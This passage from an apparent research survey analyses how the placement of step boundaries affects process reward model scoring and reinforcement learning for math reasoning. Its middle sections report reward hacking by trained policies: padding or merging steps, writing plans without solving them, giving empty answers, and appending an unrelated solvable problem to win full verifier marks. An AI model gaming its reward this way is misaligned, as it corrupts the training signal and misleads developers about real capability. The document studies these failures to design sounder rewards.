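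The maximum uses only the highest step score, so it should detect errors poorly. It was the worst rule overall, but it beat the other three when the smallest base model scored solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, with 36.65% accuracy against 35.62% for the minimum. If a rule that ignores bad steps can be the most accurate, the PRM's low scores must often be misleading. Differences in accuracy between rules partly reflect which of the PRM's scoring errors each rule happens to avoid.

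Such errors can reduce accuracy more in larger pools. With an ordinary PRM built on the same small base model, trained with cross-entropy and scoring each solution by its minimum step score, accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral-7B's solutions to GSM-Plus fell from 43.6% with eight candidates to 29.5% with 128. A larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution with an undeserved high score. The effect of step boundaries could grow in the same way, since a larger pool is also more likely to include a wrong solution that is cut in a way that raises its score.

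The reversed pass processes the end of a solution before the first step, so moving a boundary near the end can change even the first step's score, which would not depend on that boundary in an ordinary PRM. The experiments did not test this effect, and they did not include the last score as an aggregation rule.

### Why average accuracy hides the effect of the cut

All these comparisons change the rule and keep the cut fixed, so they don't measure sensitivity to the cut, which is how much one rule's choices change when the step boundaries move. A rule could be the most accurate when steps end at blank lines but not when each sentence is a step, and results from the first cut alone would not show this.

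Accuracy would be a weak measure even if researchers tested both cuts, because gains and losses can cancel. In the GSM8K comparison of the product and the geometric mean, the two rules chose different solutions on almost a quarter of the problems but had the same accuracy.

Changing which solution is chosen cannot affect accuracy when every solution in the pool is correct. Zheng sorted MATH-500 cases by difficulty, keeping only those in which the product and the geometric mean both initially chose a correct solution. At the easiest level, only 36 of 227 cases had a wrong solution in the pool, so any choice would have been correct in the other 191. Yet after a deletion, the choice changed in 22.4% of the cases at this level under the product and 11.8% under the geometric mean. At the hardest level, 239 of 377 cases had at least one wrong solution, so a changed choice was more likely to affect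 accuracy.

A PRM that is worse at judging steps can also have higher best-of-N accuracy. In another comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a PRM trained on their own rollout data averaged 65.9% in best-of-8 selection, while one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. On *ProcessBench*, the first scored 40.1 and the second 56.5. Cutting the same reasoning differently could make a PRM much worse at locating errors without lowering its best-of-N accuracy.

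## How a trained policy exploits step counting

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy, so which candidate a particular cut favours is largely accidental. In reinforcement learning, the scores feed back into the policy. If solutions with more line breaks earn slightly higher rewards, training makes line breaks more likely. A policy can raise its reward by writing more steps without better reasoning, which is called step inflation, or by packing the solution into fewer steps, which is called step reduction. Researchers have observed both, once in the same study.

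Most methods in this section build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution receives a reward. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones.

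### A reward for the share of correct steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 113,000 worked solutions that enclose every step in tags, so the policy itself placed the step boundaries. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, using 16 solutions per problem. Their verifier is a generative PRM that explains and judges each step, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They compared four rewards. Here n is the number of steps, k is the number judged correct, and y is 1 for a "yes" verdict and 0 for a "no". Accuracy is the average over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

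| Reward | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Process-Aware | y | 41.13% |
| Step-Augmented | 0.4(k/n) + 0.6y | Lowest of the four |
| Selective Advantage | The advantage from y, kept only on steps whose judgment agrees with it | 44.0% |
| Global Step-Reward | 0.8 × advantage from y + 0.2 × advantage from step judgments | 41.19% |

Training on known correct answers gave 38%. These figures are rough. The main results table in *ScalePRM* implies 45.1% for the Process-Aware reward on the same three benchmarks, and that discrepancy is larger than Selective Advantage's lead.

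Under the Step-Augmented reward, the average reward and the average number of steps rose together throughout training. One problem was to find the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy reached the correct answer, 70, in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270.

If w steps are wrong, k/n equals 1 − w/n, so each extra correct step raises it. With one wrong step, k/n is 18/19 = 0.947 in the shorter solution and 38/39 = 0.974 in the longer one. After multiplying by 0.4, the difference adds about 0.011 to the reward, and further splitting could add only another 0.010. A solution with no wrong steps gains nothing, because k/n is already 1. Splitting a wrong step into two wrong steps lowers k/n, so finer cutting raises the reward only when the PRM scores the added steps as correct.

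GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a gain of 0.011 can have a large effect when the rewards in a group are close together. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem get the verdict "no" and contain one wrong step each. Eight have 19 steps and earn 0.379, and the other eight have 39 steps and earn 0.390. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same size as a verdict-only reward would produce if half the solutions were right and half were wrong. If eight of the 16 solutions had instead earned the full reward of 1, the 0.011 would change the advantage by only about 0.035. The incentive to add steps is therefore strongest on problems where every solution gets the same verdict.

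Like *SeekJudge*, *rePIRL* (2026) averages process rewards instead of summing them. But it averages over tokens, whereas the Step-Augmented reward averages over steps, which the policy defines.

### Growth without a step average

Selective Advantage uses only the verdict as its reward, yet step counts grew even more under it when training included no step penalty. A token keeps its solution's advantage if that advantage is zero or positive and the PRM judged the token's step correct, or if the advantage is negative and the PRM judged the step incorrect. All other tokens get an advantage of zero. This is meant to avoid penalizing correct steps in failed solutions or rewarding wrong steps in successful ones.

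Rahman and colleagues blame the verifier. As solutions grew longer, it marked only a few steps as incorrect, so most steps kept their advantages and the selection had almost no effect. This explanation fits solutions with positive advantages, but the rule works the other way in failed solutions, where steps judged correct lose their negative advantage.

The training objective averages over the tokens of each solution. If a failed solution has an advantage of −1, steps of equal length and one step marked wrong, its average token advantage is −0.1 with ten steps and −0.025 with forty. Long failures therefore receive almost no penalty while long successes keep their full credit, which would favour length even if the verdicts were accurate. The verdicts may also have become more lenient as the solutions grew, and the published curves can't separate the two causes.

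### How pooled normalization leads to one step

Global Step-Reward comes from *RL Tango* (2025), a method that trains a policy and its verifier together. It has three stages:

1. Each of a solution's K steps gets +1/K if the verifier judges it correct and −1/K if not.
2. The step rewards of all solutions in the group go into one pool. Each reward is normalized by subtracting the pool's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
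3. A token's step advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps.

*RL Tango* divides by K to remove the policy's bias toward a particular number of steps. This works after the first stage, because every fully correct solution then totals 1, but the second stage brings the bias back.

Suppose the group contains one correct solution with a single step and another with ten. The pool holds one reward of 1 and ten rewards of 0.1, so its mean is 2/11 = 0.182 and its standard deviation is 0.259. The single-step solution has the mean subtracted once, and the ten-step solution has it subtracted ten times. Their first tokens receive

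- single step: (1 − 0.182) / 0.259 = +3.16
- ten steps: (1 − 10 × 0.182) / 0.259 = −3.16.

Both solutions are entirely correct, but training makes one more likely and the other less likely. If the longer solution has K steps instead of ten, the advantages become +√K and −√K, so the gap widens as K grows. Rahman and colleagues give the step term a weight of 0.2, which reduces the advantages in the ten-step example to +0.63 and −0.63. If every verdict in the group is the same, the verdict term is zero and can't offset these advantages.

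In the paper's runs without a step penalty, the average number of steps fell to one after an initial period. The paper's explanation is that a single step earns the full reward of 1, while each of several steps earns only a fraction of it. This explanation is incomplete because ten rewards of 0.1 also add up to 1. The fall to one step also depends on subtracting the pooled mean.

The verifier also contributed to the exploit. When the policy put a whole solution inside one pair of tags, the verifier still divided it into parts and usually marked the first part correct. The solution then received the full step reward of 1, and later mistakes did not reduce that reward.

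Whether the policy is pushed toward fewer or more steps depends on the sign of the pooled mean. If every step in both solutions is wrong, the rewards are −1 and −0.1, the signs reverse, and the ten-step solution is favoured. The policy therefore collapses into one step only if the verifier approves most of what it reads. Collapse also isn't inevitable in practice. *RL Tango* reports that its method doubled accuracy on AIME 2025 compared with GRPO on outcomes alone. Its verifier also loses reward when its step numbering differs from the policy's, which should discourage the verifier from splitting a step.

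Summing PRM scores before normalizing them can push a policy toward more steps. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) adds up the scores of a step and all later ones, without dividing by the number of steps, and then normalizes the totals across the group. Suppose a group contains a one-step solution and a ten-step solution, and every score is 1. The one-step solution has a total of 1, while the ten-step solution has totals that fall from 10 at the first step to 1 at the last. After normalization, the first token gets −1.35 in the one-step solution and +1.62 in the ten-step solution. *VeriGate* limits how often this can happen by using these scores only when every sampled answer is wrong.

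They also prove that shifting or rescaling all totals for a problem together leaves their advantages unchanged. Splitting steps adds more to the totals of early tokens than to those of late ones, so the proof does not cover it. They acknowledge that their method inherits the policy's segmentation and that poor segmentation can weaken credit assignment.

### From summed scores to the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied what happens when step scores are simply added. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, and it gives wrong steps negative scores. Blank lines separate the steps. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the return at step t is the sum of the scores from there to the end. Without discounting, this is

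Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ.

Every further step with a positive score raises the return of all tokens before it, and the total has no upper limit.

Their example is a nine-step response in which the first three steps are "thinking", or planning, and the other six carry out the solution, with errors. The planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training on such responses makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Cutting the same text into more steps could widen this gap. If each planning step were split in two and both halves kept the original score, the first step's return would rise from 2.54 to 5.25.

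Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to write plans without carrying them out. In one response to a trigonometry problem, it lists seven numbered stages, such as combining terms and applying identities, but never calculates the value.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score, then

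Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w.

The return can no longer grow with the number of steps. In the nine-step example, all steps now have negative returns, and the first incorrect step has the largest. The method, called PURE, approximates the minimum by giving low scores most of the weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The weighted scores are still summed, and the total approaches the lowest step score as T approaches zero. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which leaves a small incentive to split good steps. For scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.95, the weighted total is 0.846. Replacing the first step with ten copies of itself raises the total to 0.907, although the lowest score is still 0.80. The effect disappears when one step is clearly wrong, because a strongly negative score gets nearly all the weight.

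| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Known answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| PRM scores, minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The contrast with summed scores is large enough to be convincing. The last row's lead over known answers alone is less certain, because almost all of it comes from AMC 2023, a small benchmark where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, and because the table reports the best checkpoint of each run.

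### A baseline that counted steps

The minimum did not end the dependence on step count, because an advantage also needs a baseline to subtract. Cheng and colleagues considered two. Let m be the average weighted score per step in the other responses to the same problem. A step-level baseline subtracts m once for every remaining step:

Aₜ = (rₜ* − m) + (rₜ₊₁* − m) + … + (rₙ* − m).

Suppose two responses have weighted scores that each add up to 0.8, but one has a single step and the other has ten. For the single-step response, m is 0.08 and the advantage is 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72. For the ten-step response, m is 0.8 and the advantage at the first step is 0.8 − 10 × 0.8 = −7.2. As with Global Step-Reward, subtracting a positive average once per step penalizes steps.

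With this baseline, the policy learned to put everything into one very long step. Cheng and colleagues print a response that has many lines but no blank line, so the PRM scored it as one step, which defeats the purpose of a PRM. The problem gives a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32 and asks for the median to the base, which is 30. The response places the corners at coordinates that contradict the given lengths and gets √545, about 23.3.

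Their remedy is a token-level baseline:

Aₜ = rₜ* + rₜ₊₁* + … + rₙ* − b.

Here b is based on the returns at every token of the other responses, divided by the maximum response length. Each token's advantage includes b once, however many steps follow, which removes the direct penalty for having more steps.

A third failure remained even with the minimum and the token-level baseline. After enough training on PRM scores alone, the policy began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this began at around training step 270. The PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so a harmless sentence gets a high score. Using the minimum adds to the problem, because removing steps can never lower the minimum score. Using known answers for a tenth of the problems reduced this behaviour, because an empty response can't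 match the correct answer.

### Moved boundaries, added text and changed reasoning

A policy can raise its reward by moving step boundaries within the same text, adding redundant text, or reasoning differently. All three change the step count, but only the first is re-segmentation. Because a trained policy writes new text after every update, none of these runs isolates the effect of re-segmentation.

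| Reward in training | Observed result | Closest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Augmented | More steps | All three, in the printed example |
| Selective Advantage | More steps | Not separated |
| Global Step-Reward | One step | Moved boundaries |
| Summed scores | Plans without solutions | Changed reasoning |
| Minimum, step-level baseline | One very long step | Moved boundaries |
| Minimum, PRM scores only | Empty or irrelevant answers | Changed reasoning |

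The two solutions to the number-base problem show several of these behaviours together. The early version uses three steps to introduce and convert the two numbers, and the late version uses ten. Some of the extra steps come from splitting, such as giving "This simplifies to b + 7" its own step. Others are padding, such as a first step about needing to understand the problem and the notation. The algebra also differs, since the early solution substitutes k for b + 7 and the late one rewrites 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56. The late version also contains a new mistake, listing 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discarding it two steps later.

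Token counts would help tell these behaviours apart. If the number of steps doubles while the number of tokens stays the same, the policy is mainly moving step boundaries. But Rahman and colleagues plot only step counts and rewards.

Redundant text is the best documented of the three. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warned that a policy could earn an excessive return by repeating unnecessary steps. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards from an ordinary PRM rose quickly while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell. Both results concern added text, so they provide little evidence about how much a line break alone changes the reward.

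No 2026 study appears to have repeated the step-count experiments from *ScalePRM* or PURE. The nearest result is outside mathematics, in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which trains small models to answer questions from a given text. Each sentence of reasoning counts as a step and earns +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not. The models inflated the number of steps by padding their reasoning with correct sentences that added no information. The method now penalizes such sentences. A simpler penalty for similarity to earlier sentences could accumulate in long solutions and punish useful steps on related points.

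In *VeriGate*, Agrawal and colleagues also trained policies directly on the product of step scores, which falls when steps are split and the parts keep the original score. Yet among these policies' wrong answers, those with high products generally had more words and more steps than those with low products, so the PRM must have scored their steps highly enough to outweigh the extra factors. The study compared answers with one another and did not track step count through training, so it does not establish that training on the product increased the step count. But it shows that the direction of change predicted from a formula can be wrong when a real PRM supplies the scores.

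As a counterexample, *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a reward that gives 3 points for at least three lines of thinking, whether or not the answer is right. In an audit on 1,319 grade-school problems, the trained policy wrote 6.13 lines on average. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). According to the audit, the policy was not simply adding empty lines, but this test would not detect a policy that spread the same arithmetic over more lines. The reward also stops growing at three lines, so it gives the policy no incentive to write more.

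### Step penalties and format rules

Rahman and colleagues say that both inflation and collapse occurred without "step penalties", but they give no formula for a penalty and don't say which of their reported accuracies include one. A fixed penalty per step would be hard to set. Under the Step-Augmented reward, adding a correct step to a solution with n steps gains 0.4w / (n(n + 1)), where w is the number of wrong steps. With one wrong step in 19, the gain is about 0.00105, so a penalty of that size would cancel it. The penalty of 0.02 that *EST-PRM* tested on untrained insertions is 19 times the gain and would push the policy toward fewer steps. If no step is wrong, splitting gains nothing, and any penalty would favour merging steps. Under Global Step-Reward, a penalty for extra steps would speed up the collapse, so a useful penalty there would have to apply to solutions with too few steps.

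The format rules used by Rahman and colleagues address a different problem. They require exactly one answer tag, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer. Without them, the policy attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one it could solve. The verifier scored the appended problem and gave full marks. With PRMs as verifiers, training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell almost to zero. The rules stopped this, but they don't restrict the number of steps in a solution. The 39-step solution comes from a run that used them, and a solution written as one long step would satisfy them too.

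Other replies change how the reward adds up. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* proposes two:

- Its Delta mechanism rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one. The differences cancel, leaving a multiple of the first step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. Later steps can't raise this total, although it still depends on where the first step ends.
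- Its Clip mechanism gives most steps a reward of 0 and only low-scoring steps a negative reward. Extra good steps then earn nothing, but a poor step that is split into two poor steps costs twice as much, so the policy still has a reason to merge them.

A reward can also measure progress in tokens. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier reward for wrong solutions that rises with the share of steps before the first error. If five of ten steps precede the error, the share is 0.5. Splitting each of those five steps in two raises it to 10/15, or 0.67. The paper's own method instead gives a fixed credit to the tokens in the correct opening part, so splitting that part doesn't change the reward. Cutting the faulty step more finely still can, because its correct beginning may move into the credited part.

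Giving credit for tokens can also reward padding. *Cliff* (2026) works out when a wrong solution could gain by lengthening its correct opening. Each token in the opening has the advantage λA − b, where A is the advantage of a correct solution before an offset b is subtracted, and λ is the share of A credited to the opening. Lengthening can't help if λA is at most b. Since b was only about 0.05 in practice, λ would have to be very small to meet this condition, and the main experiments set it to zero. *Cliff* doesn't treat all lengthening as a fault, because extra tokens may be real reasoning that takes the solution further before it fails. The judge has to distinguish such reasoning from padding, because the advantage formula treats both the same way.

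## What aggregation needs in order to ignore the cut

A correction based on step count can cancel the effect of a cut for one solution but worsen it for another. Granularity invariance is a stricter property, which requires the solution score to be the same for every cut of the same text. One way to get it is to make the step scores fit the aggregation rule so that merging or splitting steps doesn't change the solution score. Another is for the evaluator to compute the score from the text alone, ignoring the writer's step boundaries.

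### The composition condition

Suppose a solution has two steps with scores a and b, and merging them produces a single step with score m. All five aggregation rules return a lone score unchanged, so the merged version scores m. If A is the aggregation rule, invariance requires

m = A(a, b).

With three steps, the order of merging must not matter either:

A(A(a, b), c) = A(a, A(b, c)) = A(a, b, c).

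If every merge of steps in a text satisfies these equations, the solution score is the same for every cut, because merging can reduce any cut to a single step without changing the score.

Suppose two adjacent steps score a and b. To guarantee the same solution score after they are merged, the PRM must give the merged step a × b under the product, the lower of a and b under the minimum, and b under the last-score rule. All three rules give the same result however the scores are grouped, so the cut doesn't matter if the PRM returns the required score. A wrong merged score changes the product unless another step scores zero, but it can leave the minimum unchanged if another step has the lowest score.

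The mean fails for a more basic reason. Assume that a merged step's score depends only on the scores of its parts. If merging the two steps of a solution with scores a and b leaves the mean unchanged, the merged score must be (a + b)/2. In a three-step solution with scores a, b and c, the mean is (a + b + c)/3, and merging the first two steps gives [(a + b)/2 + c]/2. These are equal only if c = (a + b)/2. Merging the last two steps instead requires a = (b + c)/2, and both equations hold only if a = b = c. The same argument applied to the logarithms of the scores rules out the geometric mean.

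Dropping the assumption doesn't help much. A PRM could keep the mean constant by giving the merged step a score of (2a + 2b − c)/3, but that score depends on c, the score of a later step that an ordinary PRM has not yet read when it scores the merged one.

### Why accurate correctness scores multiply

For correctness scores, the product rule follows from the chain rule of probability. Divide the text into the smallest pieces that anyone would want to judge, numbered 1 to n. Let F(t) be the probability that pieces 1 to t are all correct, with F(0) = 1. A step that covers pieces s + 1 to t has the correctness score

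F(t) / F(s),

which is the probability that its pieces are correct, given that everything before them is. For a cut with boundaries after pieces t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, the product is

F(t₁)/F(0) × F(t₂)/F(t₁) × … × F(n)/F(tₖ₋₁) = F(n).

Every intermediate term appears once above a line and once below it, so all of them cancel, wherever the boundaries are.

The condition "given that everything before them is correct" is essential. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, write the probability that a partial solution is correct as a product of step probabilities, each conditioned only on the question. This is valid if errors in different steps are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose a step is correct with probability 0.9 and the next step restates it. The probability that both are correct is also 0.9. The conditional scores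 are 0.9 and 1, which give the correct product of 0.9. The unconditional scores are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81, and each further restatement lowers it by another 10%.

The derivation also assumes that later text does not change the verifier's estimate of whether earlier steps are correct. For example, suppose one step guesses a root of an equation, and the next substitutes it and finds that both sides agree. Without the check, a verifier might reasonably give the guess 0.8. The check should score 1, so the product is 0.8. If the two steps are merged, the verifier scores the guess and the successful check together and can return nearly 1. The two cuts therefore get different scores, even though each score is reasonable given the text available at that point.

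Small scoring errors cause more trouble in practice. If eⱼ is the error in the logarithm of step j's score, then

ln(product) = ln F(n) + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

If a PRM's scores are all half a percent too low, their product is 0.95 times the true value when the text is cut into ten steps and 0.82 times when the same text is cut into forty. Random errors partly cancel, but their combined spread still grows with the square root of the number of steps. Using four times as many steps therefore quadruples a systematic error and doubles a random one.

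Such a small systematic error is also hard to detect. For steps that are right 99% of the time, estimating the true rate to within a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes about 1,600 labelled steps. A PRM can look very well calibrated on individual steps even when the product of its step scores depends heavily on how the reasoning is cut.

The evaluator can avoid accumulating errors by estimating F(t) directly at each boundary, as a model trained on the cumulative labels of Uesato and colleagues does. The last score then contains one error instead of k. A sharp drop from one score to the next still indicates where the reasoning went wrong.

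Accurate probabilities satisfy the condition for the minimum only when just one part of the merged step is in doubt. A severity grade based on the worst error in each step would always satisfy it, for example 1 for no error, 0.5 for a slip and 0 for a serious mistake. Yes-or-no judgments that mark a step wrong if any part of it is wrong satisfy the conditions for both the minimum and the product. However, all solutions without a detected error then tie at 1, so best-of-N needs another way to choose among them.

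### Prefix values and telescoping sums

Let v(t) be the prefix value after position t, and v(0) the value before the solution begins. The last score is v(n) under every cut. Another option is to score each step by how much it changes the value, and add up the changes:

[v(t₁) − v(0)] + [v(t₂) − v(t₁)] + … + [v(n) − v(tₖ₋₁)] = v(n) − v(0).

This is called a telescoping sum because the intermediate values cancel. The starting value v(0) depends only on the problem, so the sum and the last score rank solutions to the same problem identically. Neither changes when a solution is cut into different steps, as long as the boundary markers do not affect the values.

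*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes several works that hold that process rewards should measure progress. The plain telescoping sum is the simplest reward of this kind, but small modifications can make the cut matter again. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures progress by the log-probability that the model gives to the known correct answer. To stop redundant steps from earning credit, it credits a step only if the step raises this log-probability above its level after every earlier step. If each credit is the excess over the previous best, the total is the highest value measured at a step boundary minus the starting value. On an invented scale, a solution that starts at 0.40, peaks at 0.90 and ends at 0.85 earns 0.50 if a boundary falls at the peak, but can earn as little as 0.45 if none does.

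*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) applies the telescoping identity to single tokens. A standard reward model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, using only its output at the final token. Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two terms to the training loss. One penalizes the squared difference between each intermediate output and the final one, and the other penalizes the squared difference between the outputs at neighbouring tokens. The best possible output at any token is then the expected final reward given the text so far.

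The effect on the intermediate outputs is large. Nikulkov tested whether a model could pick the preferred response when given only the first half of each. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed (92.6% and 92.5%). In one example, a response listing the Fibonacci numbers has 10 in place of 8. The coherent model's score drops sharply at the error and partly recovers afterward, while the standard model's score moves erratically throughout.

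The sum is invariant with or without coherence, because the changes in any function of the preceding text add up to its final value minus its starting value, even if the intermediate outputs are noise. Coherence makes the individual changes informative, but here it is only approximate. Nikulkov found that the intermediate outputs still deviate systematically from the true expectation, though less so for longer prefixes.

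### What the end value leaves out

An invariant score based on v(n) doesn't reflect how the solution reached its answer, so it can't distinguish a flawless solution from one that recovered from an error or one whose errors happened to cancel. Once a solution has stated the correct answer, its prefix value is 1 by definition, however bad the reasoning was.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on 521 solutions from *ProcessBench* that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On the largest group, 259 solutions to Omni-MATH problems, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the faulty step in 1.2% of them. A PRM trained from the same base model on human labels found it in 28.2%. Zhang and colleagues note that relying on the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

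Keeping the intermediate readings helps only if they are good enough to locate errors. An 8-billion-parameter math version of Nikulkov's model scored 44.9 on *ProcessBench*, the best result among the models trained without step labels. Nikulkov compares it with a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on step labels, which scored 78.3. The 7-billion-parameter version of that PRM is a fairer comparison, and Zhang and colleagues report a score of 73.5 for it. The gap is still wide, although the two models also differ in their base models and training data.

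The telescoping sum has a further weakness in reinforcement learning, where the reward for each token can depend on the cut. If each token receives the sum of the value changes for its own step and all later ones, its reward is v(n) minus the value at the start of its step. In the earlier solution, the readings are 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and we can let v(0) be 0.4. The text between the second and third positions, where the value falls from 0.9 to 0.5, receives 0.05 if a step starts at the second position. If the boundaries are at the third and fifth positions instead, the same text receives 0.55. The solution's total is 0.55 under both cuts, but the policy gets a different training signal for the error.

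Chen and colleagues combine both kinds of score. Their model has one output for the correctness of each step and another for the prefix value, and it scores a solution as

f = g + βh,

where g aggregates the correctness scores, h is the latest prefix value and β sets its weight. They list the product, minimum, maximum and average as possible choices for g. With the product and accurate conditional probabilities, both terms are invariant, so f is too, and it still penalizes faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems, choosing among 512 solutions with their model gave 50.4% accuracy, against 47.3% for an ordinary PRM. They did not test whether the combined score stays the same after re-cutting.

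### Weighting each step by its length

The plain mean fails because a merged step counts once where its parts counted twice. Weighting each step score by the number of tokens in the step removes this problem. If step j has nⱼ tokens, the score is

(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ).

A token-weighted mean doesn't change when a step is split and both parts keep its score, because their weights add up to the original weight. In general, it stays the same only if the score of a merged step is the token-weighted average of its parts' scores. For example, merging 30 tokens scored 0.95 with 10 tokens scored 0.55 must give 0.85. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the merged score would instead be their product, about 0.52. The token-weighted mean is therefore invariant when scores measure average quality, but not when they measure the probability that a step is correct.

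An evaluator can also score every token and average the scores. If the input contains no step markers, this average does not depend on where the steps are cut, regardless of what the token scores mean, because it does not use step boundaries.

Token weighting removes the gain from extra line breaks, but both versions still reward extra words. If 100 tokens score 0.50 and another 100 score 0.95, the mean is 0.725. Adding 200 tokens of harmless restatement at 0.95 raises it to 0.84. With prefix values, a policy could raise its average by reaching a nearly certain answer early and then repeating itself, because each additional token would score high.

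### Averaging over many cuts

An evaluator can remove the writer's boundaries, cut the text at random many times, aggregate the step scores for each cut, and average the results. For example, it could toss a coin at the end of each sentence to decide whether to place a boundary there. The expected score then depends only on the text.

A solution with 20 sentences has 19 internal sentence ends, so it can be cut in 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways, and the evaluator has to sample. If a solution's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across cuts, the average of 25 random cuts has a standard error of 0.01. An error of that size could still reverse the order of two close candidates, so the random choices should be reproducible. One PRM run covers every cut if the boundaries only determine where scores are read, but each cut needs its own run if the PRM takes inserted markers as input.

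Many of these cuts will also take scores at positions where the PRM was never trained to score. A small test in *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this lowers selection accuracy only slightly. The test moved the scoring positions from line breaks to five random positions per solution, and two existing PRMs each chose among 64 solutions by comparing their minimum scores. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 86.2% for Math-Shepherd and from 88.7% to 87.7% for ER-PRM, another PRM trained on rollouts. The paper reports only accuracy for this test, so individual scores may have changed much more.

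Averaging scores over random cuts removes the influence of any one cut but keeps any bias that all the cuts share. For example, a solution with more sentences gets more random boundaries, which can still lower its score when step scores below 1 are multiplied together. The writer can therefore affect the score by joining two clauses with "and" instead of separating them with a full stop.

### One verdict for the whole solution

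Scoring the complete solution once treats it as a single step, so it needs no aggregation rule. The evaluator should still remove line breaks and step labels first, because they may affect the judge's score. Rahman and colleagues got better results when they used the verdict alone as the training reward than when they combined it with the share of correct steps.

Zhang and colleagues found that an outcome reward model, which gives a solution a single score, was nearly as good as a PRM at choosing a solution but much worse at finding the faulty step. With eight candidates per problem, their 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 69.3%, and an outcome reward model of the same size averaged 68.9%. On *ProcessBench*, where they had the outcome model score partial solutions one at a time, it reached only 38.9, against 78.3 for the PRM.

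A single score can still take the process into account. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which concerns agents that repair software, scores a completed attempt against a list of criteria written for the task:

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K.

Here qₖ is how well the whole attempt meets criterion k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. The task determines the number of terms, so an agent can't add terms by dividing its work into more steps. Among failed attempts, the one that came closest to the faulty code can score highest. This scoring depends on a judge that can follow a long attempt and criteria that an agent can't meet just by appearing to work carefully.

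### Letting the evaluator place the boundaries

If step scores are needed, the evaluator can replace the writer's boundaries with ones set by a fixed rule. The simplest rule puts a boundary after every sentence. Two more complex rules put boundaries where the writing model's continuation was uncertain.

*AdaptiveStep* divides a solution into steps using the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. Liu and colleagues sample solutions, collect these probabilities, and choose a threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it. Each token below the threshold ends a step. The 2% figure comes from a remark in the psychology literature about how much of human thinking is deliberate, which is a weak reason for choosing it. They then label each step with eight rollouts and train a PRM on the result.

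In mathematics, only 2.7% of the uncertain tokens were line breaks, while 29% were conjunctions. Mathematical expressions contained 3.85% of all tokens but 21% of the uncertain ones. For code, the rule produced an average of 5.69 steps per solution, compared with 14.4 lines. In code, 80% of the uncertain tokens were in comments, mostly where the model was planning what to write next.

Liu and colleagues trained PRMs on two base models, Llama and Mistral. The Llama version was the best of the tested PRMs in three of four combinations of writing model and benchmark. They also used PRMs to select among likely next tokens whenever the writing model had low confidence. The table shows the accuracy of a Mistral-based writing model under this method.

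| Guide | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 25.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | 75.7% | 27.6% |
| AdaptiveStep PRM, Mistral | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| AdaptiveStep PRM, Llama | 79.5% | 28.6% |

Compared with Math-Shepherd, which also builds on Mistral, the Mistral version is better on one benchmark and worse on the other. The PRMs also differ in their training problems and in how their makers generated the solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. The scoring-position test comes closer to isolating it. Scoring at five random positions instead of at uncertain tokens lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 90.2% for the Llama version and raised it from 85.8% to 87.0% for the Mistral version, so choosing uncertain tokens at scoring time showed no consistent benefit.

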